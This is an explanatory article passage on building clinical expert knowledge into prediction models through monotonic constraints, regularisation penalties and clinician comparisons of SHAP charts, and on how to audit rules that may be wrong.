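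Koklev added monotonic constraints to models that predict whether borrowers will default, using five public datasets and three programs. On the two largest datasets, AUC fell by 0.2% or less. On a set of Polish companies, with constraints on 41 of 64 features and only 7,352 companies in training, AUC fell by 2.4% on average. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got 12.9% worse, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed most of the decline in performance.

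### Why the rules cost so little

Vallon and colleagues attribute the result to underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, then determines which model the developer gets. These models may behave very differently on patients unlike those in the data.

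A small example shows how this could produce the fault. Suppose a model calculates risk as a · T + b · G, where T is the tumour's stage and G is the overall stage of the cancer. In the training data, T and G happen to be equal for every patient, so only the sum a + b affects the fit. Here are two models with a sum of 1:

| Weights | Risk when T = 2 and G = 2 | Risk when T = 3 and G = 2 |
|---|---|---|
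| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| a = −1, b = 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two models make the same prediction for every patient in the training data, but in the second a worse tumour lowers the predicted risk. Requiring both weights to be at least zero excludes the second model and leaves the first, which fits just as well. Real features are rarely this closely linked, but the stages of a cancer overlap a great deal.

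D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the behaviour the expert wants reduces accuracy on the available data. The diseased leaves on agar are an example, because the network lost some accuracy on the original photographs once it could no longer rely on the agar. The prostate rules reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the model gained little from breaking them.

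The direction of the rules still mattered. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could only rise with age or stage, the model did significantly worse at every training size. The data therefore contain information about the directions, but not enough to stop an unconstrained model from getting them wrong in places.

As the training data grew, the average gap between the constrained and unconstrained models' predictions shrank at first and then levelled off. Vallon and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap reflects a true difference in behaviour, while chance matters more in small samples. Comparing two unconstrained models trained on different samples would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

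### Asking clinicians to choose between models

Vallon and colleagues envisioned inferring rules with something like RLHF, the method that trains chatbots from human preferences. Clinicians would choose between two models' predictions for each patient. The researchers tested only whether clinicians can make useful comparisons and didn't train a model on the answers, so we can't tell from the study whether stated or inferred rules lead to better predictions.

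Comparing predictions from two survival models is harder than comparing two chatbot answers. A reader can see how the answers differ, but a survival model outputs only a number, and a clinician can't tell from "71%" and "74%" which model better reflects the disease. Vallon and colleagues therefore explained the predictions with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the individual features, and displayed the five largest contributions for each model as a bar chart.

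Six clinicians watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions to check that they could read the charts. Each then saw 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw one chart from the constrained model and one from the unconstrained model, in random positions, and chose the one that seemed to show the better prediction. They did not know how the models differed.

The models had trained on data from 400 patients. With that much data, the two kinds are about equally accurate but often behave differently. The researchers drew nine pairs of models from the quarter of training runs with the largest SHAP distance, which is the sum of the differences between two models' feature contributions. Half of the patients came from the quarter on which a pair differed most. Both choices should have made the differences easier to see than usual.

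Even so, the clinicians showed no overall preference for the constrained model, which followed the clinical rules. They chose it 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). They chose it more often when the two models differed more. Each extra unit of SHAP distance raised the odds of choosing it by about 34% (p = 0.031), although the standard error implies a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 3% to 76%.

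Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians can recognise the better model when the difference is large enough. The overall share of comparisons in which clinicians chose the constrained model makes this less certain. If they guessed when the charts were similar and chose well when the charts were different, that share should have been above half. A share above half is within the confidence interval, but the observed figures suggest that clinicians leaned towards the unconstrained model when the charts were similar. They were also no more confident when they chose the constrained model (an average of 2.62 out of 5) than when they chose the unconstrained one (2.65). Since no two clinicians saw the same patient, we don't know whether they would have agreed.

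The charts may be part of the difficulty, because a monotonic rule concerns how a prediction changes with a feature, and each chart shows a patient at only one stage. A clinician can see that the T stage lowered the patient's predicted survival, but not that a worse stage would have lowered it less. The developer could show the same patient's predicted survival at all ten stages, which would make any rise obvious. But it might be simpler to ask whether survival should ever rise with the stage, as the survey does.

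### Turning expert knowledge into a penalty

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of an effect and lets the data determine its size. Experts often know other things, such as which features matter most, and explicit regularisation turns this knowledge into a penalty.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, ask the expert only for a list of features that she knows to be important. Their EYE penalty for a linear model is

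‖θ_U‖₁ + √(‖θ_U‖₁² + ‖θ_K‖₂²)

where θ_K holds the weights of the features on her list and θ_U the weights of all the others. ‖θ_U‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and ‖θ_K‖₂² is the sum of their squares.

Suppose a known risk factor and an unfamiliar feature always have the same value, and the model needs a total weight of 1 but can divide it between them in any way. The EYE penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the known factor, about 1.21 if it is split equally, and 2 if it is all on the unfamiliar feature, so the model uses the known factor. A simpler penalty of ½θ_K² + θ_U would lead to the same choice here. But if the total weight had to be 10, that penalty would be lowest with 1 on the known factor and 9 on the unfamiliar one, because the squared term grows faster than the linear one. EYE avoids this because doubling all the weights doubles the penalty.

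The penalty also applies to the expert's features, so a listed feature that doesn't help with prediction should get little weight. In two tasks predicting patients' risks, the models' most important features matched established risk factors much better with EYE than with other penalties, while accuracy remained good. This shows that the penalty works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the models are better, because the penalty is designed to favour known risk factors.

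An expert can also rank features. Small, Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, worked with doctors who search thousands of abstracts for the few that bear on a clinical question. If the question is about beta blockers, the word "β-blocker" strongly suggests that an abstract is relevant, "humans" suggests it weakly, and "rats" suggests that it isn't. Their method trains a linear classifier with a weight w for each word by solving

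minimise ½‖w‖² + C₁ Σ ξᵢ − C₂ Σ ρ_αβ

subject to w_α − w_β ≥ ρ_αβ

along with the usual conditions that make ξᵢ measure the error on abstract i. Here α is a word that the expert ranks just above β. Training makes each ρ as large as it can, so ρ equals the gap between the two weights, and C₂ sets the reward for a wider gap. Despite the method's name, nothing requires ρ to be positive. If the labels strongly favour the opposite order, the classifier can adopt it and lose some of the reward.

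For a review of proton beam therapy, one clinician sorted 81 terms into nine ranks. A classifier that used these ranks found relevant abstracts better than one that learned only from labels, and its advantage was largest when few relevant abstracts had labels. A second review gave similar results with only 22 terms. Small and colleagues point out that a rival method requires doctors to mark the important passages in every abstract, which they are reluctant to do.

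The researchers compared their method with a rival method on film reviews in which people had marked the relevant passages, and the ranked words did better. But no expert had ranked the words. The researchers derived the ranks from the reviews' own labels to imitate an ideal expert, so the result doesn't directly show that stated knowledge works better than feedback on single cases.

### How long the expert's influence lasts

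The simplest penalty pulls an estimate towards a value that the expert supplies. Suppose that a developer wants to estimate the share m of patients who survive with a rare type of tumour. The data contain n such patients, with outcomes yᵢ of 1 or 0, and the expert expects a share of e. The developer minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − m)² + λ(m − e)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = (n × mean + λ × e) / (n + λ)

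The expert's value counts as much as λ extra patients. If the mean in the data is 0.6, the expert expects 0.2 and λ is 10, her influence fades as patients accumulate. A hard limit of 0.2 doesn't fade at all:

| Patients | Estimate with the penalty | Estimate with a limit of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.596 | 0.20 |

Whether the penalty should fade depends on why the expert and the data disagree. If ten patients were unusually lucky, the expert's value helps at first, and later patients will correct the mean. If she is wrong, the data will gradually outweigh her mistake. But if the data are biased, perhaps because only the fittest patients with this tumour were treated, another thousand patients chosen in the same way will repeat the bias. The penalty then fades while the expert's knowledge is still needed, whereas the limit keeps that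 knowledge in force.

Multiplying the penalty by n as well as λ, as Wang and colleagues do, removes the fading. The estimate becomes (mean + λe) / (1 + λ), which doesn't depend on the number of patients. With λ = 1, it is 0.40 for both ten patients and a thousand. The same happens when a developer divides the total loss by n but leaves the penalty as it is, which is easy to do without noticing.

The expert's influence can also vary from case to case. *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (Park, Megahed and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a company would win a contract. Salespeople expected the chance of winning to fall as the price rose, but at high prices, which were missing from the training data, the model's predictions changed erratically or even rose. Park and colleagues estimate how well the training data represent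 each new case, then give the expert's judgement more weight in poorly represented cases. This still assumes that the well-represented cases are free of bias.

### When the expert is wrong

The routes make different demands on an expert, and her mistakes have different effects.

| | Monotonic constraint | Penalty | Comparisons of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert needs to know | That an effect always goes one way | Which features matter, or a likely value | Which of two predictions is better, case after case |
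| What happens to a mistake | It stays, however much data arrives | It fades if λ is fixed and the loss is a sum | It becomes part of the learned reward |
| What an auditor can read | The list of rules | The expert's list or value, and λ | The answers, but no rule |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that survival is 70% among patients with a low PSA and 80% among equally many patients with a moderate PSA. If the developer doesn't let predicted survival rise with PSA, the model's best fit is 75% for both groups. Both predictions will be wrong, and training on more patients won't correct them. The actual direction of the effect is a research question. *Comparison of survival in patients with low vs. intermediate prostate-specific antigen concentrations* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how a low PSA relates to survival in 233,554 patients, divided by tumour stage and Gleason score.

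A rule can also be correct about the disease but fail to hold in the data. If surgeons operate on advanced tumours only when patients are otherwise healthy, then among patients who had surgery, those with a worse stage could live longer. The clinicians judged how a change in stage would affect a patient, but the model predicts how long patients in the register lived. A hospital might do better without the constraint if it wants accurate forecasts for similar patients, but might keep it if it wants to compare outcomes for the same patient at different stages.

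Koklev tested the effect of wrong directions by reversing all the constraints in XGBoost. This lowered AUC by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.9% for the correct constraints, and by 21.2% on one dataset. The result suggests that reversing a rule and checking whether accuracy falls is a simple way to audit it. But the test doesn't always work. On the Polish companies, the loss from reversed constraints was only 1.6 times the loss from correct ones, and on a small German dataset the loss from reversed constraints was not statistically significant.

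Koklev reversed all the rules together, as did Vallon and colleagues, so one mistaken rule could have gone unnoticed among eight good ones. An auditor should reverse or remove them one at a time. Even then, if the problem is underspecified, meaning that many models fit the data equally well, a wrong rule may reduce accuracy as little as a right one. The auditor then needs evidence from outside the data, such as studies of other patients.

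Checking that a model obeys a stated rule is much easier. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive tests, which change one feature of a case and compare the two predictions. An auditor can raise each patient's T stage by one step and count how often predicted survival rises. With XGBoost's constraint, the count should be zero. If the hospital can't retrain a model, it can use the method in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024). This method replaces each prediction with a range and uses held-back data to make the ranges wide enough that clear violations stay below a chosen rate.

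A model that learned from clinicians' comparisons would have no list of rules to check. If the clinicians shared a mistaken belief about PSA, that belief would be spread across hundreds of answers, none of which mentions PSA. The model might also learn to produce charts that look plausible to clinicians without predicting survival any better. An auditor would still need contrastive tests to find out what the model had learned, and someone would have to state which changes in the predictions are acceptable.
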